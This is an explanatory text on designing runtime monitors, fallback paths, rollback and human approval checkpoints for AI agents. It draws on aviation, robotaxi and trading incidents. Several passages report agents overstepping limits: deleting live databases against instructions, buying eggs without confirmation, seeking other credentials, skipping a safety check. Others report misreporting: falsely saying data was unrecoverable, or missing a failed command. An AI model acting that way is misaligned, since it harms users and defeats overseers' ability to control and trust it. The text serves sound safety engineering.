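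| Rule check | A short program rejects payments above $5,000 | Read and test the code | A wrong payment of $4,000 |
| Model-based monitor | A second model compares the invoice with the order | Test it on many known cases | Mistakes that it shares with the agent |

Permissions and rule checks run outside the agent's model, so the model cannot override them even if a forged invoice leads it to treat a payment as urgent. A prompt instruction never to pay more than $5,000 gives much weaker protection because it works only if the model follows it, and even the most compliant agent in the Princeton tests sometimes broke rules.

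Rules for software also need a safe set. Suppose a company has $120,000 in its account and owes $90,000 in wages on Friday. A rule that only prevents an overdraft would let the agent spend all $120,000 on Thursday. Like the car two feet from the wall, the account would still be within its limit, but the company would be unable to pay the wages. The rule should reserve the wages and cap the agent's spending at $30,000. It has to check the running total as well as each payment, because many small payments can also do damage.

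Rules cannot determine whether an invoice describes the work the supplier did, or whether a letter refusing a claim gives a lawful reason. A second language model can make a reasonable attempt at both. But that model is another complex function in ASTM's terms, and nobody can prove it correct by reading its code, so evidence about its error rate has to come from testing.

Rules should therefore set the outer limits, and a designer can give them substantial credit in a safety calculation. The model-based monitor can work inside those limits, where it may hold or refuse an action but may not approve one that the rules forbid.

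Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from industry, universities and civil society, recommends monitoring agents as they act and halting them or alerting a person when something looks wrong. Monitoring is most needed when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, or the agent has persistent memory and can freely choose its tools. Because no single control catches everything, the report recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

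### One true alarm in 102

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if unsafe actions are rare. Let q be the share of actions that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe actions that the monitor detects and f the share of safe actions that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is real is

dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

Suppose one action in 10,000 is unsafe, and the monitor detects 99% of unsafe actions but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Then 10,000 actions will produce on average 0.99 true alarms and 99.99 false ones, so about one alarm in 102 is real.

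| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 102 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten makes each alarm about nine times as informative, whereas perfect detection would make it hardly more informative. The false-alarm rate is also easier to measure than the detection rate, because ordinary work supplies plenty of safe actions to test on, while measuring detection requires a large collection of realistic unsafe ones.

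How much the false alarms matter depends on what each one triggers. If a person spends five minutes on every alarm, the monitor in the first row creates more than eight hours of work for each unsafe action it finds. If an alarm only sends the action to a second automatic check, the burden may be trivial. After a second check with the same error rates, about half of the remaining alarms would be real, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar comparison between aircraft and lifts. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a minor nuisance because people can usually take the stairs, but a fighter that pulls up for no reason may ruin its mission.

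### What the monitor cannot see or fix

A monitor can respond wrongly if its inputs are wrong. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), so it could be vulnerable to errors in either. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a faulty navigation unit could even cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS guards against this by checking its inputs and not intervening when they fail the checks, but this leaves the pilot unprotected.

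If a robotaxi's monitor gets its list of obstacles from the AI vision system that steers the car, it shares that system's errors. When the vision system misses a pedestrian, the monitor correctly calculates the braking distance for an empty road. A separate radar that measures the gap directly would give better protection. Running the monitor and backup on a shared computer causes a similar problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex guarantees safety only while both keep running, so a crash of their operating system can remove that guarantee. Making the monitor simpler does not prevent these common-cause failures.

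The word "unsafe" may also have no definition that a program can check. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the example of a robot told to find and wash a cup. A closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding the cup, and a completed washing motion does not prove that the cup is clean. Legal decisions are even harder to check, because an insurer's monitor can confirm that a refusal letter cites a clause of the policy, but not that the clause applies. Suppose the insurer's lawyers have identified twenty equally common ways to break the law, and rules can reliably detect eight of them. Those rules would reduce unlawful decisions by at most 40%.

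Finally, the backup may be unable to recover from the situation in which it takes over. In the braking example, the monitor assumed that the vehicle could brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces that to 3 m/s² and the model accelerates during the delay, a vehicle that was travelling at 72 km/h when the monitor intervened will hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h. This happens even though everything works as designed, because the safe set was based on the wrong braking rate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how well designers can describe the region from which the backup can recover.

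Software agents often have no obvious backup. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, a simple program that stops it may leave some records in both and others in neither. Under ASTM's coverage rule, the agent could not start such a job unless a tested backup could finish or undo it from any point.

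## Fallback paths: stopping safely, continuing with less, and undoing

A backup controller is useful only if it can bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. The planned route to that state is called a fallback path. A train's fallback path is short because the train can brake and stand still, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. A software agent can stop, but stopping does not fix the problem if the agent has already charged a customer for half an order.

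### How far away the safe state is

Engineers have four terms for what a system does after a fault.

- A fail-safe system moves to a safe state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train.
- A fail-silent component sends no output instead of wrong output. An Airbus flight-control computer behaves this way when its two channels disagree and it disconnects itself.
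- A fail-operational system keeps doing its job. The Airbus computers are fail-operational as a group, because another one takes over.
- Graceful degradation means giving up some functions or performance to keep the essential ones.

A system can go straight to a safe state that is close, but if the safe state is far away, the system has to keep operating, perhaps in a reduced form, until it gets there. A system that goes silent when it stops is safe only if something detects that it has stopped. For example, a fraud-monitoring AI agent that has crashed looks the same as one that has found no fraud, unless the agent regularly signals that it is running.

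The fallback can also fail before it reaches the safe state. If it fails at a constant rate λ and takes time τ to get there, the chance of this is about λτ. The table uses an invented rate of one failure per 10,000 hours.

| System | Safe state | Time to reach it | Chance that the fallback fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at 160 km/h, braking at 0.9 m/s² | Standstill | 49 seconds | 1.4 in a million |
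| Small aircraft near an airport | On the runway | 19 minutes | 32 in a million |
| Airliner over an ocean | On the runway | 3 hours | 300 in a million |

A fallback that is good enough for the train may therefore need its own backup on the airliner. The safe state also depends on circumstances. A train can safely stop almost anywhere, but if it catches fire in a tunnel, it should normally keep going to a place where passengers can get out.

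### Planned degradation in an Airbus

Airbus pilots steer with a sidestick that sends signals to computers, which interpret them under one of three main sets of rules, called laws. Under normal law, the computers treat a stick movement as a request for a manoeuvre and limit any command that would stall the aircraft, bank it too steeply, fly it too fast or overstress it. After certain combinations of failures, the aircraft drops to alternate law, which still limits the stress on the structure but removes or weakens most of the other protections. Under direct law, the position of the stick sets the position of the control surfaces, with no protections.

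Each step down removes functions that the remaining equipment can no longer support. Stall protection, for example, lowers the nose when sensors show that the wing is close to stalling. If those sensors are wrong, stall protection could push an aircraft that isn't stalling towards the ground, so switching it off is safer. But the pilots then have more work and less protection just after something has broken.

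A company could plan similar steps for a customer-service agent. Normally the agent issues refunds of up to $200. If it loses its connection to the order records, it still answers questions but only drafts refunds, which a clerk checks and sends. If the model is down, customers fill in a form. Each mode needs its own tests, because if the agent spends only one hour in a thousand in the second mode, the company gets very little experience of how it behaves there.

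### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

In automated driving, the safe state is called a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available. SAE J3016, which defines the term, is a set of definitions and states that safety is outside its scope.

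On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman reconstructs what happened next from reports by investigators Cruise had hired.

| Seconds after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the crash as a side impact |
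| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car's first stop was a better safe state than the one it was heading for. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A side impact called for pulling over.

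The fallback therefore relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. The car's body hid her from its laser sensors at the moment of impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never identified them. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a second identical system would probably have made the same choice. A much cruder signal, a wheel spinning faster than it should, limited the harm. It did not depend on recognising a person, and without it the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

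Cruise had a reason to prefer pulling over, because its cars had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that public criticism of this may have influenced the design. But moving with a person trapped does far more harm than blocking a lane. If it did 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute (an invented ratio), pulling over would be the better choice only if the chance that someone was trapped were below one in 1,000, and no car that has just hit an unidentified object can establish that. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance, which helps only if staff are free to answer.

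Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Developers can't expect to find such a rare case through test driving, so they have to ask, for each fallback, what would happen if the diagnosis that triggered it were wrong.

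### Emergency landings and trading halts

Garmin's Autoland is a fallback for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if it detects a loss of cabin pressure or an incapacitated pilot. It picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio and lands.

Garmin Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, five years after certification. A King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. According to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged by itself and chose an airport near Denver. It announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service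 Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. They left the system on, ready to take over if it malfunctioned, because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and could not switch off only some of the system's functions.

The landing is encouraging, but it is weak statistical evidence that Autoland is reliable. More than 2,500 aircraft now have the system, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one real activation. By the formula behind the rule of three, one success in one use gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. Confidence in a rarely used fallback therefore has to come almost entirely from tests.

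A financial exchange can quickly reach a safe state by stopping trading. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The fall in stock-index futures ended after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused the main contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. US regulators later introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast. They also set new rules for halting the whole market when it falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.

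A trading pause is harmless only if nothing else depends on the price. On August 24, 2015, the new rules caused more than a thousand pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Because some of those shares were not trading, dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

### Half an order

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a task that an agent should not abandon midway. A customer asks an AI agent to book a trip, and the agent books a flight, then a hotel, but cannot get a car. If it stops there, the customer has paid for a trip that may be useless. Programmers have several tools for handling such partial failures, most of them much older than AI agents.

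The simplest way to undo an agent's work is for an operator to restore a saved state, a stored copy of the agent's conversation, plan and files. (Programmers call this a checkpoint.) Restoring the copy repairs the agent's own records but does not change anyone else's. If the agent has booked a flight, the airline still has the booking, but the restored agent may have no record of it and book another. *ACRFence* (2026) describes the same problem with payments. After a restore, a language model tends to write a new reference number for the transfer, so the bank treats the second attempt as a new payment.

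Repeat-safe requests prevent duplicate bookings. An ordinary program, not the model, creates one reference number for each booking and stores it before sending anything. If the airline receives the same number twice, it returns the first result instead of booking again. This also makes it safe to retry when a reply is lost. In an invented example, the airline makes 100,000 bookings, but 1% of its replies get lost. An agent that retries those bookings with new numbers creates 1,000 duplicates, which reusing the original numbers would avoid.

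Within one database, a transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. If one company sold the flight, the hotel and the car, a single transaction could cover all three. This rarely works across separate companies, because the airline would have to hold the seat until the hotel and the car company had answered. Perera and colleagues note that long transactions can severely slow a busy system.

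The usual alternative is a saga, a series of small transactions, each with a compensating action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Perera and colleagues built a version for AI agents.

1. A program outside the model records each action in a log before the agent carries it out.
2. If an action fails, the program retries it when the error looks temporary.
3. If that does not help, it asks a language model for an alternative, such as another car company.
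4. If there is none, it works backwards through the log and cancels the hotel, then the flight, using the confirmation numbers it stored.
5. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

On complex problems, the researchers found this method at least 1.5 to 8 times better than letting a language model plan the recovery, both in running time and in the amount of text processed. But one simplification is risky. If the program finds no compensating action, it assumes that there is nothing to undo, so it would treat a payment to a stranger like a search for hotels. It would be safer to assume that such an action is irreversible.

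Compensation can fail too, since every cancellation has to work. Another agent may also have relied on the booking, for example to arrange a taxi from the airport, so cancelling the flight leaves an unneeded taxi still booked.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

These tools suggest a way to sort an agent's actions before it starts work.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the trip | What must exist beforehand |
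|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The earlier state can be restored exactly | Editing the draft itinerary | A saved copy |
| Compensable | A second action makes up for the first, often at a cost | Booking the flight | A tested way to cancel, and the confirmation number |
| Irreversible | Nothing restores the earlier state or makes up for its loss | Sending a passport scan to the wrong hotel | A check before the action |

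*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar division, including a category for partly compensable actions, and requires explicit authorisation for actions that are not compensable at all. Few agents can undo much at present. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and was even rarer for outside effects such as payments and deletions.

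A designer can also use the classes to decide the order of the steps. In an invented example, cancelling the flight costs $100, cancelling the hotel or the car is free, the hotel is full 3% of the time, and no car is available 10% of the time. If the agent books the flight first, the chance that it has to cancel is 1 − 0.97 × 0.90, or 12.7%, which costs $12.70 per order on average. If it books the flight last, it never pays the fee. For the same reason, irreversible steps should come after every step that could still fail.

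Designers can also move an action into a safer class. Deleting a file is irreversible unless someone has kept a copy. Sending an email is irreversible once the recipient has read it, but if the system holds outgoing mail for ten minutes, the sender can cancel it during that time.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a customer of the cloud company Railway. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

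A delay helps only if someone discovers the mistake before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and the office reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours will have passed, so a 48-hour delay would not save the database unless an alert reaches someone at home.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad new version. The operator gives the new version a small share of the work, compares its results with the old version's, and increases the share only if the results look right. If a faulty agent loses $50 on each of 100,000 orders a day (these figures are also invented), trying it on 1% of them for a day costs $50,000 instead of $5 million. Staged release requires someone or something to compare the results, and a tested way to return to the old version.

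### Knight Capital and the rollback that made things worse

Knight Capital, a large US broker, had neither on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a routine update caused a loss of more than $460 million.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had previously activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

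Technicians installed the new code in stages, starting on July 27, but one of them missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old software had been safe only while no order used the flag, but incoming orders still carried it, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. An operator could make the same mistake by returning an agent to an older model while keeping the new prompt, tools and stored memories, a combination nobody has tested.

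Knight's safe state was to be disconnected from the market. Each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, and its router had no automatic stop. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any system that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they passed the limit within the first second. Knight relied on staff to notice this on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits.

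Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. The SEC (2013) described it as its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

### What Replit's customer got back

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no more changes. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records.

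The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, although the data was real, and that he lost about 100 hours of work. He nearly treated a reversible deletion as irreversible because he had asked the agent that caused it whether the data could be recovered.

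The agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database for both development and the running app. Its chief executive announced separate databases for the two, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit's *Data recovery* page says customers can now restore a live database to an earlier moment, up to 7 or 28 days back depending on what they pay. It warns that this does not restore the app's code, so a customer who restores only one may end up with a mismatch like Knight's.

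### Designing a fallback that works

Many systems need several safe states, and designers should decide in advance when to use each one. For the travel agent, the right one depends on the last step it completed. If it has booked nothing, it can stop. If it has booked only a refundable hotel, it should cancel. If it has bought a nonrefundable flight, it should probably go forward and look for a train or taxi instead of a car, or hand the order to a person. A short program can make this choice from the log. When the log is incomplete or the situation is unclear, the best choice is the one with the least harmful worst case. For a car that has just hit something, that usually means staying still.

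A fallback should also not depend on whatever has just failed. As with redundant channels, designers can list what the fallback shares with the main system, such as sensors, power, network, passwords and models. PocketOS had backups, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that they were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one deletion removed both. Making the backups more reliable would not have helped, because the same deletion would still have removed them. Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, but PocketOS could not have counted on that.

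This is also why the agent that made a mistake should not be in charge of repairing it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's Gemini coding agent tried to create a folder, did not notice that the command had failed, and destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one to the folder that did not exist. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the missing folder. A more capable model would make fewer such mistakes, but any agent with a false record of what it did will plan its repairs from that record. Logs and backups that the agent cannot alter let another program or a person start from what really happened.

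Finally, people have to practise using the fallback. Cruise had written instructions for responding to a crash, but Koopman reports that staff did not follow them because they were "too manually intensive". A bystander, not the staff, called the emergency services. A drill might have revealed both problems. For a software agent, a useful drill is to stop it at a random point in a test order, restore the database and the code on a separate machine, and check that every booking is either complete or cancelled.

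Drills carry their own risks, particularly when the system returns to normal. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but it did not ask more broadly what would stop its other systems from sending wrong orders. Ten months later, another system sent wrong orders and nothing stopped it.

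## Human checkpoints: which actions need approval, and how many people that takes

Some mistakes cannot be undone. If an agent sends a passport scan to the wrong hotel, no saved state or compensating action can bring the scan back, so any check has to happen before the scan is sent. Where a short program cannot make that check, designers often add a human checkpoint, where the system must wait for a person to decide whether it may proceed. People are slower and more expensive than software, so designers have to choose which actions need approval and how many reviewers to employ.

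### Five ways to involve a person

The main forms of human review differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Form | How it works | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The system proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it | Nothing happens |
| Two-person approval | Two people must each accept the action | Nothing happens |
| Veto window | The system announces an action and carries it out after a fixed delay unless a person objects | The action goes ahead |
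| Review of exceptions | The system handles routine cases alone and refers the rest for approval | Routine cases go ahead and the others wait |
| Audit by sample | A person checks some of the actions afterwards | The action has already happened |

A veto window is not strictly a human checkpoint, because the system can proceed without anyone making a decision. If the reviewer doesn't respond, they may have agreed or may not have seen the notice in time. In a hypothetical case where a reviewer sees 90% of the notices in time and recognises 60% of the errors in them, the window stops only 54% of errors.

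When two people must approve an action, the chance that both miss a problem is the product of their individual miss rates only if they err independently, as with two models that must both accept a payment. Independence is unlikely if the second person can see that the first has already signed.

An audit mainly measures errors and prevents few of them. Suppose an insurer's system makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them unlawful, and a lawyer checks a random 200. The lawyer will find two unlawful decisions on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. About 98 will stay uncorrected, but the insurer gets an estimate of its error rate that it could not get from complaints alone.

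### In the loop, on the loop and the ten levels

People often describe these arrangements with two looser terms. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without their decision, as with approval, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene, as with a veto window. An auditor is in neither position for any single action. Readers can't tell much about the quality of a review from the term "human in the loop", since it covers both an accountant who spends an hour on a contract and a clerk who clicks "approve" every ten seconds.

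*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a finer scale, with ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. At levels 2 to 4 the computer only offers options. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. Review of exceptions uses level 5 for the referred cases and a higher level for the others. If the AI model itself chooses the exceptions, this is close to level 9, and a mistake that the model does not detect never reaches a reviewer.

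Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also apply the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank may keep the choice at level 5, with a clerk approving every loan, but let an AI model gather and summarise all the evidence. The clerk then decides based on what the model found, and has no way to notice a document the model missed.

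*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capabilities. Designers therefore do not have to give a more capable model a higher level of autonomy.

### Where a checkpoint belongs

Whether an action should wait for a person depends on how much harm it could do, whether anyone can reverse it, how much time there is, and whether the reviewer can see something the system cannot. The table applies these tests to four actions.

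| Action | Possible harm | Reversible? | Time available | What a reviewer can add | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft report | Small | Yes, from a saved copy | Hours | Little | Audit by sample |
| Pay a supplier whose bank details have changed | Large | Often not | A day | A phone call to the supplier | Approval |
| Refuse an insurance claim | Large for the claimant | Partly, on appeal | Days | Questions to the claimant | Approval |
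| Brake for a pedestrian | Death | No | Under a second | Nothing in time | Runtime monitor |

Designers most easily overlook the tests in the last column. Reviewers, like redundant channels, add more when they draw on a separate source of information. A reviewer who sees only the invoice the agent has already read adds much less than one who can phone the supplier on a number from an old contract.

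Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar way of sorting actions for its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project without one, because version control keeps the earlier copies. Most other actions, such as running system commands, fetching web pages and changing files elsewhere, must pass a check first.

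### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. Review saves money on average if

p × L × d > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.2% of an agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses $5,000, a reviewer catches 60% of them, and a review costs $4. The expected saving per review is 0.002 × $5,000 × 0.6 = $6, which is $2 more than the review costs. At the same error and detection rates, a review breaks even when a wrong payment would lose $4 / (0.002 × 0.6), or about $3,300. The company should let payments with a smaller potential loss through unreviewed.

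L should be the loss that remains after any recovery, so it is smaller for actions that can be reversed. If the bank can usually retrieve four-fifths of a wrong payment, L falls to $1,000 and the saving to $1.20. The cost of review should include the delay and the harm from wrongly blocked payments. A reviewer who wrongly holds one good payment in 100, at a cost of $50 each time, adds about $0.50 to the average cost of a review.

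Averages can make a checkpoint look less useful than it is. Suppose a tenth of the payments go to new bank accounts, and 1.1% of those payments are wrong, compared with 0.1% of the others. The average is still 0.2%. A review saves an average of $33 on a payment to a new account but only $3 on any other, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing only payments to new accounts gains $2.90 per payment, averaged over all payments, compared with $2 for reviewing everything, and needs a tenth of the staff.

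The rule treats one loss of $5 million as equal to 1,000 losses of $5,000, which is wrong for a company that would go bankrupt from the single loss. It also requires putting a dollar value on harm to people. Where nobody can defend such a value, it seems better to require approval for the whole class of action and use the formula only to decide how much time reviewers should spend on each case. The law may also require a person to decide, regardless of the formula's result.

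### Sending reviewers the uncertain cases

A confidence threshold is a common way to save reviewers' time. The agent rates its confidence in each answer, and a person reviews only the answers below a cutoff, such as 80%. This works only if the agent is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, a property called discrimination.

In another invented example, an agent processes 10,000 invoices and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers have time to check 1,000, so they check the ones in which the agent is least confident.

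| Discrimination | Wrong invoices among the 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 20 |
| 0.54 | about 25 |
| 0.9 | about 135 |
| 1 (perfect) | 200 |

The middle rows assume that the agent's confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width. The most accurate agent on Princeton's reliability tracker scored 0.54. With that score, a confidence threshold finds only about five more errors than checking 1,000 invoices at random, and the other 175 errors go through with the agent's approval. Good calibration does not solve the problem, because a perfectly calibrated agent may report the same confidence in every answer.

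The Princeton agents also gave their ratings after finishing the task, when a payment would already have gone out, whereas a checkpoint needs a warning beforehand. Facts that a short program can check, such as a new payee, a changed account number or an unusually large amount, are usually a better basis for referring a case than the agent's confidence rating. A company can still use confidence as an extra reason to refer a case, but not as a reason to skip a required review.

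### A dozen eggs for $31.43

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a user's behalf, was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes a purchase it made without asking. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop could deliver, and logged it in to some grocery services. Fowler walked away from the computer and then got an alert from a credit card app. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, plus a tip and fees that brought the total to $31.43.

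OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous cases. A later version, ChatGPT's agent mode, requests permission before purchases, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP. Such training makes unapproved actions rarer, but if the system relies on the model to flag actions that need approval, any that the model misses will go ahead without it.

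Fowler's login also gave Operator access to the cards saved in the shops' accounts, so nothing outside the model could stop it from spending money. A stronger design gives the agent no means of payment and routes payments through a separate program, here called a gate.

1. The agent sends the gate a proposed order.
2. The gate reads the payee and the full price from the shop's checkout and shows them to the owner.
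3. If the owner accepts, the gate pays that amount to that payee once. A different price or payee needs a new approval.

The second step matters because Operator reported the final price as $19.68, apparently missing some of the fees. An owner who relied on the agent's summary would have approved the wrong amount.

The gate must also be the only route to the action. In Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour, one agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Another agent's software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Both were trying to finish the job, so an agent can try to get around a control without any hostile intent.

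Approval also has to cover the specific action. Anthropic found that when its automatic checker let dangerous actions through, the checker had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague instruction as consent. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history.

### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the best current data on approval habits because they ask for approval so often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

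Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some system commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

The 97% does not by itself prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are safe, approving 97% could be perfect reviewing. To find out, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automatic checker, a second AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers knew that they were working in a test environment and not on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also sells the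 product that the results favour. Even so, the gap is too large for either fact to explain comfortably. (In the payment example, reviewers with a 13.6% detection rate would save $1.36 per review, at a cost of $4.)

The figures also show that a person reviewing commands after the checker would add little. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. If their errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16.

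Anthropic responded by replacing most of the requests with the automatic checker. This auto mode became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, called Auto-review, in which a separate agent gives the final approval.

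Auto mode is itself a model-based monitor and shares the weaknesses of such monitors. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases of an agent going further than its user wanted. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

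That advice fits the contrast between plans and commands. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants something different, but it suggests that the user has read it. A plan comes once per task, in plain language, when changing course is still easy. Requests to approve individual commands lack these advantages, and in Anthropic's experiment the testers' detection rate dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Experienced users seem to have adjusted on their own, moving from in the loop (approving each action) to on the loop (monitoring and interrupting when needed). jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on another Anthropic study, reports that automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to more than 40% among experienced ones, while interruptions rise from 5% to about 9%.

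### When requests arrive faster than people can answer

The number of reviewers limits how many actions can require approval. Suppose 20 reviewers each take one minute per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If 1,800 requests arrive in an hour, 600 are still waiting at the end, and a new request waits half an hour. After two hours at this rate, the wait is an hour. If requests then drop to 900 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 300 an hour and takes four more hours to clear.

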